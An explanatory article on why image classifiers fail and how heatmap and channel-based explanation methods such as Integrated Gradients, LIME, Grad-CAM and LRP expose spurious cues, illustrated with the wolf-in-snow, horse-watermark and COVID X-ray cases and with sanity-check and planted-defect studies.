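# Explaining Why Image Classifiers Fail: Heatmaps, Channels and Causal Tests

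## What are channels in an image classifier, and how do classifiers fail?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, which might hold a thousand everyday objects or only "tumour" and "no tumour". Most image classifiers today are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, which are millions of numbers, until its labels mostly match the ones people gave to example images. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so when a classifier gets an image wrong, there is no line of code to inspect. Researchers have built explanation methods to help people understand these decisions. Some produce heatmaps, overlays that mark the image regions a method rates as important. Others examine the network's channels, the parallel feature maps that each layer outputs.

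Much of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for validation.

### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, which is still a common choice for experiments. Its input is a crop of 224×224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Its first layer has 64 filters. Each filter is a block of 147 weights, covering 7×7 pixels in three colours. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. A high sum means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern, perhaps an edge at a certain angle. The network then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation, until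 the sums fill a grid of 112×112. It rescales these sums and sets negative values to zero. The resulting grid is called a feature map, or channel, so the 64 filters produce 64 channels.

Filters in later layers work the same way, except that they take in the previous layer's channels instead of colours. A 3×3 filter near the end of ResNet-50 covers 512 channels and so has 4,608 weights, enough to combine many simple patterns into a complicated one. Through the network, the maps shrink and their number grows, from 256 channels of 56×56 to 512 of 28×28, 1,024 of 14×14 and finally 2,048 of 7×7. ResNets also have shortcut connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, channel by channel. A channel at the end of a block therefore usually holds the sum of its own filter's output and that channel's values from earlier blocks.

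Next comes average pooling, which replaces each 7×7 map with the mean of its 49 values. The photograph is now a list of 2,048 numbers, one per channel, and the information about where in the picture each pattern appeared is gone. The last layer is linear. For every class it computes a class score, also called a logit:

class score = sum over all channels of (channel average × that channel's weight for the class)

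plus a constant. Suppose a channel averages 2.0 on the dog photograph, and its weight is 0.3 for "Rhodesian ridgeback" and −0.1 for "vizsla", a similar breed. The channel adds 0.6 to the first score and takes 0.2 from the second. A final function, softmax, turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

Because this last step is a sum, each of the 2,048 final channels adds a known amount to a score. The contribution of a channel in an earlier layer can't be read off this way, because its influence passes through many more filters, and each layer that sets negative values to zero can block it or let it through, depending on the image.

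### The counterparts in a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer as an alternative to convolutional networks. The model cuts the image into square patches, so a 224×224 image yields 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. It turns each patch into a token, which is a list of 768 numbers in the Base version, and adds a "class token" that belongs to no patch. Twelve layers then update the tokens. In each layer, twelve attention heads first pass information between tokens, and each head has its own weights for how much each token takes from every other token. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately, expanding its 768 numbers into 3,072 hidden units and compressing them back to 768. After the last layer, a linear layer computes the class scores from the class token alone.

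The closest thing to a channel in a vision transformer is a hidden unit. The same weights apply at every patch, so one unit's values across the 196 patches form a 14×14 map of where something appears. An attention head has no good convolutional equivalent because it moves information between locations, though researchers can switch a head off much as they would a channel. A patch token holds all the numbers for one location, so deleting a token removes that location from the image, while deleting a hidden unit removes one kind of content everywhere. The model doesn't average over patches before the last layer, so what a hidden unit computes at a patch can reach the class score only through attention.

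### Four kinds of failure

Many errors occur under ordinary conditions. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every apparent mistake that a large vision transformer made on a 20,000-image part of ImageNet. In one, the model labelled roughly puzzle-shaped pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". The five reviewers judged 378 of the 676 apparent mistakes to be real. In the other 298, the model's answer was right or debatable, or the official label was faulty. Of the real mistakes, 64% were confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, and about 41% would have been obvious to a person who knew the classes.

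Problems with labels have since turned out to be common. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the ImageNet validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% contained no object from any ImageNet class. The problem is worse in test sets of difficult images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% to 44% of the labels in one such set, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong. It therefore makes sense to check an image's label before examining the network to explain an error.

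Other errors appear when the picture is poor. A corruption is a change such as noise, blur or fog that degrades an image without changing its correct label. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that mistakes a bicycle for a motorbike. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) created by applying 15 corruptions, at five strengths each, to the ImageNet validation images. It scores networks by their errors relative to those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network whose score is set at 100. ResNet-50 scored 76.7. In *Suppress and Diversify*, ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network with a modern training recipe, scored 53.6, which is much better but still far from immune. In the same paper, ResNet-50 labels 75.7% of clean images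 correctly, while the baseline, apparently the same network, labels 39.2% of ImageNet-C images correctly. Very large training sets do not remove the problem either. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that a blur like frosted glass cuts the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, by 9.4%.

Adversarial examples are images that somebody has altered slightly and deliberately so that the classifier errs. The best-known one, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, is a panda that becomes a "gibbon" after a change too small to notice. It comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who attacked GoogLeNet, a convolutional network of that year. Their recipe takes one step. For every pixel value, compute whether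 raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then shift the value by a tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to the image)

They used ε = 0.007, and they explain why such a small change is enough by starting from a weighted sum. If a score adds up *n* pixel values with weights of average size *m*, shifting every value by ε in the worst direction moves the score by ε × *m* × *n*. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a shift of 0.007 moves the score by more than 1,000 times *m*, although no single pixel looks different. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore treat the two kinds of robustness as separate quantities. For corruptions, they measure average accuracy over degradations that occur in practice, while adversarial robustness is accuracy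 under the worst small change an attacker can tailor to the network.

Including attacked images in training makes classifiers much more resistant to attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four networks trained this way. Swin-L, a transformer, labelled 79.7% of clean images correctly and 62.3% under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range; for ResNet-101 the figures were 71.0% and 42.2%. The networks still did not categorize images as people do. On synthetic images built so that a given network and another would classify them differently, the given network matched people's choices about half the time, which is chance level, while the majority choice of other people matched them about 85% of the time.

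The fourth kind of failure is reliance on a spurious cue, an image feature that correlates with a class in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) cites a standard medical example, a pneumonia classifier that depends on marks identifying the hospital. Spurious cues also cause some ordinary mistakes. Vasudevan and colleagues attributed 13.8% of the 378 mistakes they reviewed to spurious correlations, including a "desktop computer" label for a picture that showed a desk, a mouse and a monitor but no computer.

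### Why the test score can look fine

Developers usually make a test set by holding back part of the collection that supplies the training images, so any accidental pattern in the collection appears in both sets. Suppose 95% of the pneumonia scans carry hospital A's tag and 95% of the healthy scans do not. A classifier that uses only the tag scores 95% on the test set. At a hospital where every scan carries the same tag, it would give every patient the same diagnosis. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes this general pattern, in which such features predict well on training data and on test data from the same source, but poorly elsewhere.

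Training can also favour the cue over the real signs of disease. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives the usual explanation. Training adjusts the weights less when less error remains. Once the network can use the tag to label most scans correctly and confidently, those scans produce little error, so they do little to make the network learn what a diseased lung looks like. The network then tends to memorise the few scans on which the tag points to the wrong label.

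To expose the reliance, a tester needs images that contain the cue without the class, or the class without the cue. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added shortcuts to the training images and compared accuracy on two test sets, one with the shortcut and one without. This method works well when the tester already knows about the cue.

A failure can also go unnoticed because there is nothing to compare the score with. Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, trained a ResNet-50 to find tumours in infrared images of prostate tissue. It reached 76.4% accuracy on the test set, which might pass as acceptable. But the same architecture reached 83.9% on ordinary stained images of the same tissue, and 83.2% on infrared images that another network had first converted to look stained, so the infrared data contained the necessary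 information. The margins of error are wide, at four to five points. When the team blurred away all spatial detail and retrained the network, infrared accuracy fell by less than half a point, so whatever the original network had learned about tissue shape added almost nothing to its test accuracy.

### What a diagnosis should deliver

Explanations of such failures often mention a channel, but they can make three different kinds of claim about it. For example, a channel in a dog classifier may seem to be related to collars. A claim about response is that the channel's values rise where a collar appears. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) treats a feature map in this way, as a map of where some visual pattern is present. A claim about sensitivity is that a very small change in the channel's values would change the class score. The gradient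 that *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses to make heatmaps measures how steeply the score would change. A causal claim is that the classifier's output does change when somebody replaces the channel's values, either by ablation, which removes the channel's information, or by a channel swap, which brings in values from another version of the image. The first claim can be true when the other two are false, because a channel may respond to every collar without affecting any score.

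A useful diagnosis names a cause that predicts errors on new images and suggests a repair. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) partly achieved this for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When the network labelled an image "Rhodesian ridgeback", it was wrong 20.9% of the time. The error rate was 31.8% among the images in which a collar feature was weak or absent, and these included almost half of all the images wrongly given this label. Overall accuracy would not have shown this pattern. The finding predicts where to expect more errors, and an obvious repair is to add training photographs of ridgebacks without collars.

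These percentages don't establish that the collar causes the errors. They could be the same if collars had no influence on the network and were merely more common on real ridgebacks than on the animals it confuses with them. In that case, the new photographs might change nothing. Singla and colleagues also measured the collar feature in a second network, one trained to resist adversarial attack, so the result does not identify any channel in the network that made the errors. They call their analysis correlational and name causal studies as a next step. For the ridgebacks, that would mean removing the collar from the picture, or its representation from the network, and checking whether the label changes.

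## How are heatmaps made, and which failures have they exposed?

A heatmap shows the importance score that an attribution method assigns to each pixel or region of an image. Methods measure importance differently. In a photograph of a dog, one method might mark the collar because slightly changing its pixels would alter the class score, while another might mark it because the score falls when a grey patch covers the collar. Either can be true without the other, so a reader needs to know how the method works to interpret the heatmap.

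### Gradients of the class score

The simplest method computes, for every pixel value, how steeply the class score would change if that value changed slightly:

importance of pixel value *i* = ∂(class score) / ∂(pixel value *i*)

A heatmap sets each pixel's brightness by the size of its gradients, usually combined over the three colours, whereas adversarial attacks use only the signs of similar gradients.

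The resulting heatmap shows where a tiny change would affect the score most, which is not the same as showing what produced the score. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found this difference in a network that plays the video game Breakout. The strongest gradients lay around the ball and not on it, because they marked where the ball would have to be to change the output most. Two refinements of the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution, draw objects in fine detail. But *Grad-CAM* points out that for a picture with a cat and a dog, their maps look almost the same for either class.

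Gradients can also vanish where the evidence is strong. Imagine a score that rises by 10 points per unit of a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 0.5, and then stays level. At a brightness of 0.8 the gradient is zero, although the pixel has contributed 5 points. Integrated Gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, handles this case by starting from a baseline image, often a black one, and blending it gradually into the real image. It averages the gradient over all the blends and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel:

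IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(b + t(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dt

Here *x* is the image, *b* the baseline, *f* the class score, and *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the example, the gradient is 10 for the first five eighths of the path and 0 after that, so it averages 6.25. Multiplying this by 0.8 gives the missing 5 points. The importance scores of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(b), according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), so the method divides the difference between two class scores among the pixels. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 steps bring it within 5% of the exact value, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019).

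The heatmap depends on the baseline. If the baseline is black, xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a black dog's fur gets no importance however much the network relies on it. A variant called Expected Gradients reduces the problem by averaging over many baselines drawn from a collection of real images.

The 2017 paper defends its formula with axioms, rules that any reasonable attribution should obey. For example, if an image and its baseline differ in one pixel and get different scores, that pixel must receive some importance. The paper also argued that only Integrated Gradients satisfied a certain set of these axioms, but other researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave four sets of axioms, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a class of methods.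 The heatmap is still not a full account of the decision. Suppose a collar raises the ridgeback score only when a dog's head is also visible. Integrated Gradients divides the joint effect between collar and head, so the heatmap doesn't show that the collar's effect depends on the head. The 2017 paper states that it does not address interactions between features.

### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers one region of the image, usually with a plain patch, and runs the network again:

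importance of region = class score of the original image − class score with the region covered

Occlusion measures how much the score falls when a region of the image is covered, but it requires many runs of the network. Covering a 224×224 image one pixel at a time takes 50,176 runs, and Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, put the time at up to several hours per image. Using patches of 10×10 pixels reduces this to about 500 runs but makes the heatmap coarser. A gradient map takes a single backward pass through the network.

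Occlusion also misses evidence that appears twice. If either of a dog's ears is enough for the label, covering one at a time changes little, and both ears seem unimportant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, met the same problem with text classifiers, where removing one word at a time often left the prediction unchanged. Their own method, LIME, hides many regions at once. It starts by dividing the photograph into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the photograph, greys out a random selection of super-pixels in each, and records the probability that the classifier gives to the class. Finally, it looks for a simple weighted sum that imitates the classifier on these copies, by choosing the weights *w* that minimise

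sum over all copies of π × (*p* − *w*·*z*)²

In this formula, *p* is the classifier's probability for a copy, and *z* is a list of ones and zeros that records which super-pixels are visible. The factor π = exp(−D²/σ²) gives more influence to copies that are close to the original, where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the influence fades. LIME gives nonzero weights to only a few super-pixels (ten in the paper's photographic example) so that people can understand the result. The heatmap shows those with positive weights. Because LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, it works with any kind of model. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Inception, a convolutional network from Google, took about ten minutes.

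LIME identifies the visible pieces of an image, called super-pixels, that best account for the probability of a class in the neighbourhood of that image, assuming their effects add up. Sometimes the effects don't add up, and sometimes the relevant property isn't in any piece. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that no selection of super-pixels could explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

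Explaining why a classifier chose one label over another requires looking at the difference between their scores. In one photograph with an acoustic guitar, Inception gave "electric guitar" a probability of 32% and "acoustic guitar" 24%. LIME marked the fretboard as evidence for "electric guitar", and the LIME paper offers this as the reason for the mistake. The positive weight means that greying out the fretboard tends to lower the probability of "electric guitar", but the network might not then choose "acoustic guitar", because the same fretboard may support both classes.

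### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

The methods above treat the network as one function from pixels to scores. Class activation maps, or CAMs, which Zhou and colleagues introduced, use its last channels. Because the class score in a network such as ResNet-50 is a weighted sum of channel averages, one can equally well combine the channels at each position first and average over positions afterwards:

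map value at a position = sum over all channels of (channel's value there × channel's weight for the class)

If a channel has a weight of 0.3 for "Rhodesian ridgeback" and a value of 10 at some position, it adds 3 to the map there. The class score is the average of the whole map plus the constant. A CAM therefore shows exactly how much each position in the last layer contributes to the score. It is less exact about the photograph, because ResNet-50's map has only 7×7 cells, which software enlarges to cover the image, and the value in each cell depends on a wide area of pixels.

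CAMs are specific to a class. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part. But the method requires average pooling followed by a single linear layer. To use it on AlexNet and VGG, another early convolutional network, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the later layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

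*Grad-CAM* removed this restriction by using gradients to find the channel weights. It has three steps:

1. For each channel *k*, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the channel's value at every position, and average these gradients. The result is the channel's weight: αₖ = average over positions of ∂(class score) / ∂(value of channel *k* at the position).
2. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results: sum over *k* of αₖ × (feature map *k*).
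3. Set negative values to zero and enlarge the map to the size of the image.

The paper includes the third step because negative regions probably belong to other classes, and without it the maps sometimes covered more than the object in question. But the step also removes evidence against the correct class, which someone investigating an error needs to see.

On a network that already has average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient at every position is proportional to the channel's ordinary weight, so Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM before negative values are removed. On other networks, Grad-CAM is an approximation. It shows where the channels that would raise the class score are active, assuming that the rest of the network behaves like a weighted sum. It also uses one weight for a whole channel, even if later layers treat the channel's values differently at different positions.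 As a result, it can highlight areas that the network cannot use, as Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau demonstrated in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. Some later variants choose the weights differently. Ablation-CAM, for example, switches off each channel and measures the drop in the score.

### The wolf classifier that used snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created the best-known failure in this literature to test whether heatmaps help people notice a bad classifier. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple linear classifier on the output of Inception's early layers. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

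Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called one husky in snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME heatmaps and answered again. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After seeing the heatmaps, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the cue.

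For the husky in snow, the heatmap marked patches of the background. The evidence that the classifier depended on snow came from the selection of the training photographs and the answers on the 60 additional ones. The team did not report removing the snow from a photograph. The experiment is therefore mainly about people, and its results are encouraging, but it is small. All the students answered twice, and there was no comparison group that got a second look at the photographs without heatmaps. Almost half had also suspected the snow without any heatmap, which is not surprising because the only two errors both pointed to it.

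### The watermark on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a defect that nobody had planted when they compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a convolutional network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. It computes a statistical summary of the small-scale patterns in an image and passes that summary to a linear classifier. The two were almost equally good at detecting horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a model ranks horse pictures above others, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

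The team made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which starts from the class score and passes it back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

relevance of input *i* = sum over units *j* of (contribution of *i* to *j* / total contribution to *j*) × relevance of *j*

If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit, the first gets three quarters of the unit's relevance and the second gets one quarter. The process continues down to the pixels, whose relevances add up to the original score.

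For one horse photograph, the network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's heatmap marked the lower left corner, which held a small copyright watermark. The researchers found similar watermarks on about a fifth of the horse pictures in this benchmark, which people had used for years without noticing them.

The heatmap only suggested that the model relied on the watermark. To check, the team removed the watermark from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model detected a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap because they change the suspected cue and leave the animal or the car as it was.

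Looking through thousands of heatmaps by hand is slow, so the team then devised Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks the heatmaps of a class to a common size and groups similar ones. The Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps fell into four groups: horse and rider, a watermark on an upright picture, a watermark on a wide picture, and hurdles or other equestrian surroundings. This range of cues is consistent with the model's high score, which a watermark on a fifth of the horse pictures could not explain alone.

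SpRAy then found a problem in the convolutional network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. The network needs square images, so the team had extended the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. Aeroplane pictures mostly have sky at the edge, so the extension gave them strips of plain blue, and one group of aeroplane heatmaps concentrated on these strips. The team again tested the finding, this time by filling in the borders differently, and the network's output changed considerably. The padding case is the more relevant one for convolutional networks. It also shows why a single striking heatmap is a poor basis for judging a model, since the pattern became clear only when the team compared many.

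### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

In 2020 several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the networks were recognising where an X-ray came from. The positive and negative images in the training data usually came from different sources, so any consistent difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis.

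DeGrave and colleagues trained networks following the published recipes. One collection combined 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital with 408 positive ones, mostly from journal figures and websites. A second collection took both kinds from the Valencia region of Spain. They measured AUC, the probability that a network gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The networks' AUCs were above 0.99 on new images from their own collection but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other collection, a loss of about half of their advantage over chance, or more. The drop occurred even with the Spanish data, which seemed better matched.

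This test showed that something was wrong but not what. To find out, the team made heatmaps with Expected Gradients, using COVID-negative training images as baselines. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted laterality markers (the letters technicians place on an X-ray to tell left from right), arrows, the corners and edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19 in any of these places.

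The researchers followed up more carefully than in the other two cases by editing some of the images. They swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and, as a control, did the same with 1,000 random patches of the same size. The marker from the positive image raised the estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative one from about one in a million to an even chance, a larger increase than all but four of the random patches caused. The marker from the negative image lowered the estimate for the positive one more than any random patch did, but only to nearly 99%. Heatmaps had also highlighted the shoulders, which tend to sit higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners raised the estimated odds of COVID-19 more than 600-fold, but the probability stayed below 1%. Markers and shoulder position therefore strongly influence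 the network, but in these examples neither was enough on its own to turn a confident answer into its opposite.

Another approach altered many features at once, using a generative network trained to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers usually gave the altered images the opposite label. This indicates that the changes included most of what the classifiers relied on, but not how much each change mattered.

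DeGrave and colleagues, writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They base this more on the drop in accuracy between collections than on the heatmaps. They also observe that some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, work in both collections, so even the remaining accuracy may not come from signs of disease. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science department at the University of Washington, that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent.

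### Can aligning heatmaps repair a network?

In these cases researchers used heatmaps to find a spurious cue, but others have tried to use them to help networks handle corrupted images. When noise or blur makes a network misclassify an image, its class activation map often changes too, shifting away from the object or breaking into pieces. Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) reasoned in *AR2* that a network might classify corrupted images better if it learned to keep its map where it was on the clean image.

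Their method begins with two copies of a trained network. One copy stays fixed, and its maps of clean images are the reference. The other copy receives each image twice, once clean and once corrupted, and training pulls both of its maps towards the reference by reducing

loss = sum over classes of [difference(clean map, reference map) + α × difference(corrupted map, reference map)]

The loss compares two maps by their mean squared difference, and α balances the two terms. The sum covers every class that ranks in the top three for either version of a small image, or in the top five for either version of an ImageNet image. This stage changes only the convolutional layers. Because the loss doesn't reward predicting the right label, AR2 alternates this stage with ordinary training on labeled clean and corrupted images.

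The table shows mean corruption error, the relative error score used by ImageNet-C, on ImageNet-C and two similar tests of small photographs, one with 10 classes and one with 100. Lower scores are better. AugMix and DeepRepair are earlier methods that add altered images to the training data.

| Network | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.2 | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| Ordinary training stage only | 82.0 | 69.2 | not reported |
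| DeepRepair | 40.5 | 61.3 | not reported |
| AugMix | 42.5 | 61.4 | 64.1 |
| AR2 | 30.4 | 48.7 | 54.0 |

Accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs barely changed, from 76.1% before to between 75.5% and 76.2% after. The improvements on corrupted images are large, but each AR2 figure combines results from 15 separate networks. Each network was trained on one type of corruption at medium strength, and the table counts its result on that same type. A user would therefore have to know in advance which type to expect. On ImageNet-C, repairing a network for one corruption made its results on another slightly worse in about a third of the combinations.

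Zhang and colleagues say that shifts in the maps correlate strongly with the loss of accuracy. This doesn't establish that displaced attention caused the errors, because the same correlation would appear if noise disturbed the channels and the disturbed channels produced both a strange map and a wrong label.

A stronger reason for doubt is that ResNet-50 uses average pooling, which averages each final channel over all positions before the class scores are computed. Activity in these channels could move from the dog to the grass behind it without changing any score, as long as its values stayed the same. Displacement at this layer therefore cannot cause an error by itself, but it may be a symptom of trouble in earlier layers, such as a filter that responds to noise in the grass as if it were fur.

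AR2 aligns class scores as well as the location of the evidence, because the average of a class activation map is the class score, apart from a constant. If a corrupted image's maps match the reference maps exactly, its scores for those classes must match too. AR2 therefore trains the network to give a corrupted photograph nearly the same scores that the original network gave the clean one, and this could produce the improvement even if location were irrelevant.

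The paper's control experiment omits the alignment stage, and its poor results suggest that alignment adds some benefit to ordinary training, at least on the small images. But the comparison may overstate AR2's advantage. After training on images with Gaussian noise, the control still had a corruption error of 166.0 on that noise, compared with 186.0 for the original network and 37.0 for AR2. The control may have been poorly tuned, since it improved so little on the same corruption it was trained on. One could test whether location matters by training another network to match only the reference class scores, ignoring where in the image the evidence lies, and comparing its errors with AR2's.

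## Can a heatmap reveal a defect nobody suspected?

Researchers found the watermark on the horse photographs and the padding around the aeroplanes by looking at heatmaps. These successes don't show how often heatmaps reveal unsuspected defects, because a team that studies heatmaps and misses a defect has nothing to report. Other researchers have therefore set up tests with known answers, either by scrambling a network's weights or by planting a defect in its training data.

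### Do heatmaps depend on the network?

A heatmap can help to debug a network only if it changes when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They progressively replaced the weights of a version of Inception trained on ImageNet with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the last to the first. After each step they made a new heatmap of the same photograph and compared it with the original heatmap. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of a set of small images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

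The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each layer on the way back to the pixels, produced almost the same heatmap even when every weight was random. Its heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Even a network that has learned nothing therefore yields the outline of a bird, which looks like a sensible explanation for the label "junco".

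With Integrated Gradients, the bird remained visible in the heatmap after the team randomised several blocks of layers, but the scores changed sign so haphazardly that their rank correlation with the original scores was about zero. The formula includes each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the photograph stays visible even when the gradients are random. Someone who looked only at the heatmap's brightness and ignored the signs would not notice that the network had changed.

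Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even an untrained network may respond to the strokes. A trained network should respond to them too, because they determine the label. The two heatmaps can then agree even if the method describes both networks correctly. ImageNet photographs may have the same effect, since many show a single object in the centre.

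They designed tasks that avoid this coincidence. In one, they deleted half of the digit in about half of the images, and the network had to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation produced clearly different heatmaps for trained and untrained networks. In the second task, the trained network's heatmap marked the espresso and left out the baboon. The evidence is example pictures, not measurements, but it is enough to refute the idea that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network. The result doesn't help a user with an ordinary photograph of one central object, because the heatmaps of trained and untrained networks may still look alike.

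Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argued against using the test to rank methods. Their first reason concerns how the test compares two heatmaps. A common measure is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. For two matching patches A and B, it includes the factor

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

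where C is a constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero and so usually get a low similarity, which the test counts as success. A method that produced pure noise would pass easily. Plain gradients are noisy, so some of their good result may come from the noise.

The second reason is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can use the lake, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark in both cases. In a ResNet, the shortcut connections also carry information past the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a 34-layer ResNet, the network's class scores still correlated with the original scores.

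Their own comparison replaced image regions with blurred copies and measured the effect on the output. This reversed the order of the methods. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP, the method used to find the horse watermark, predicted the effect better than plain gradients did. A heatmap that persists after every layer has been randomised deserves suspicion, but how much a heatmap changes is a poor measure of its quality.

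### Planted defects

Passing a sanity check is weak evidence that a heatmap will expose a hidden flaw. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagined an engineer who receives a trained network for knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. They asked whether explanations would lead her to the tag.

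They trained networks on three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, grading arthritis from an X-ray of the knee, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. To plant a defect, they altered the training images of one class by adding a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blur over the background. They then checked whether each network had come to rely on the cue, using images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to some other class:

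spurious score = share of these images that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added

If 90 out of 100 hand X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added, the score is 0.9. The team called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. Because the score comes from altering images, the team could tell without a heatmap which networks depended on the cue.

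They compared heatmaps by SSIM in three ways:

- **Known-cue detection** compares a spurious network's heatmap of an image containing the cue with an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue. A high value means that the method finds the cue.
- **Cause for concern** compares the heatmaps of a spurious and a normal network for an image without the cue. A high value means that a user who sees only such images has nothing to alert her.
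- **False alarm** compares the heatmaps of a normal and a spurious network for an image containing the cue. A high value means that an innocent network looks guilty.

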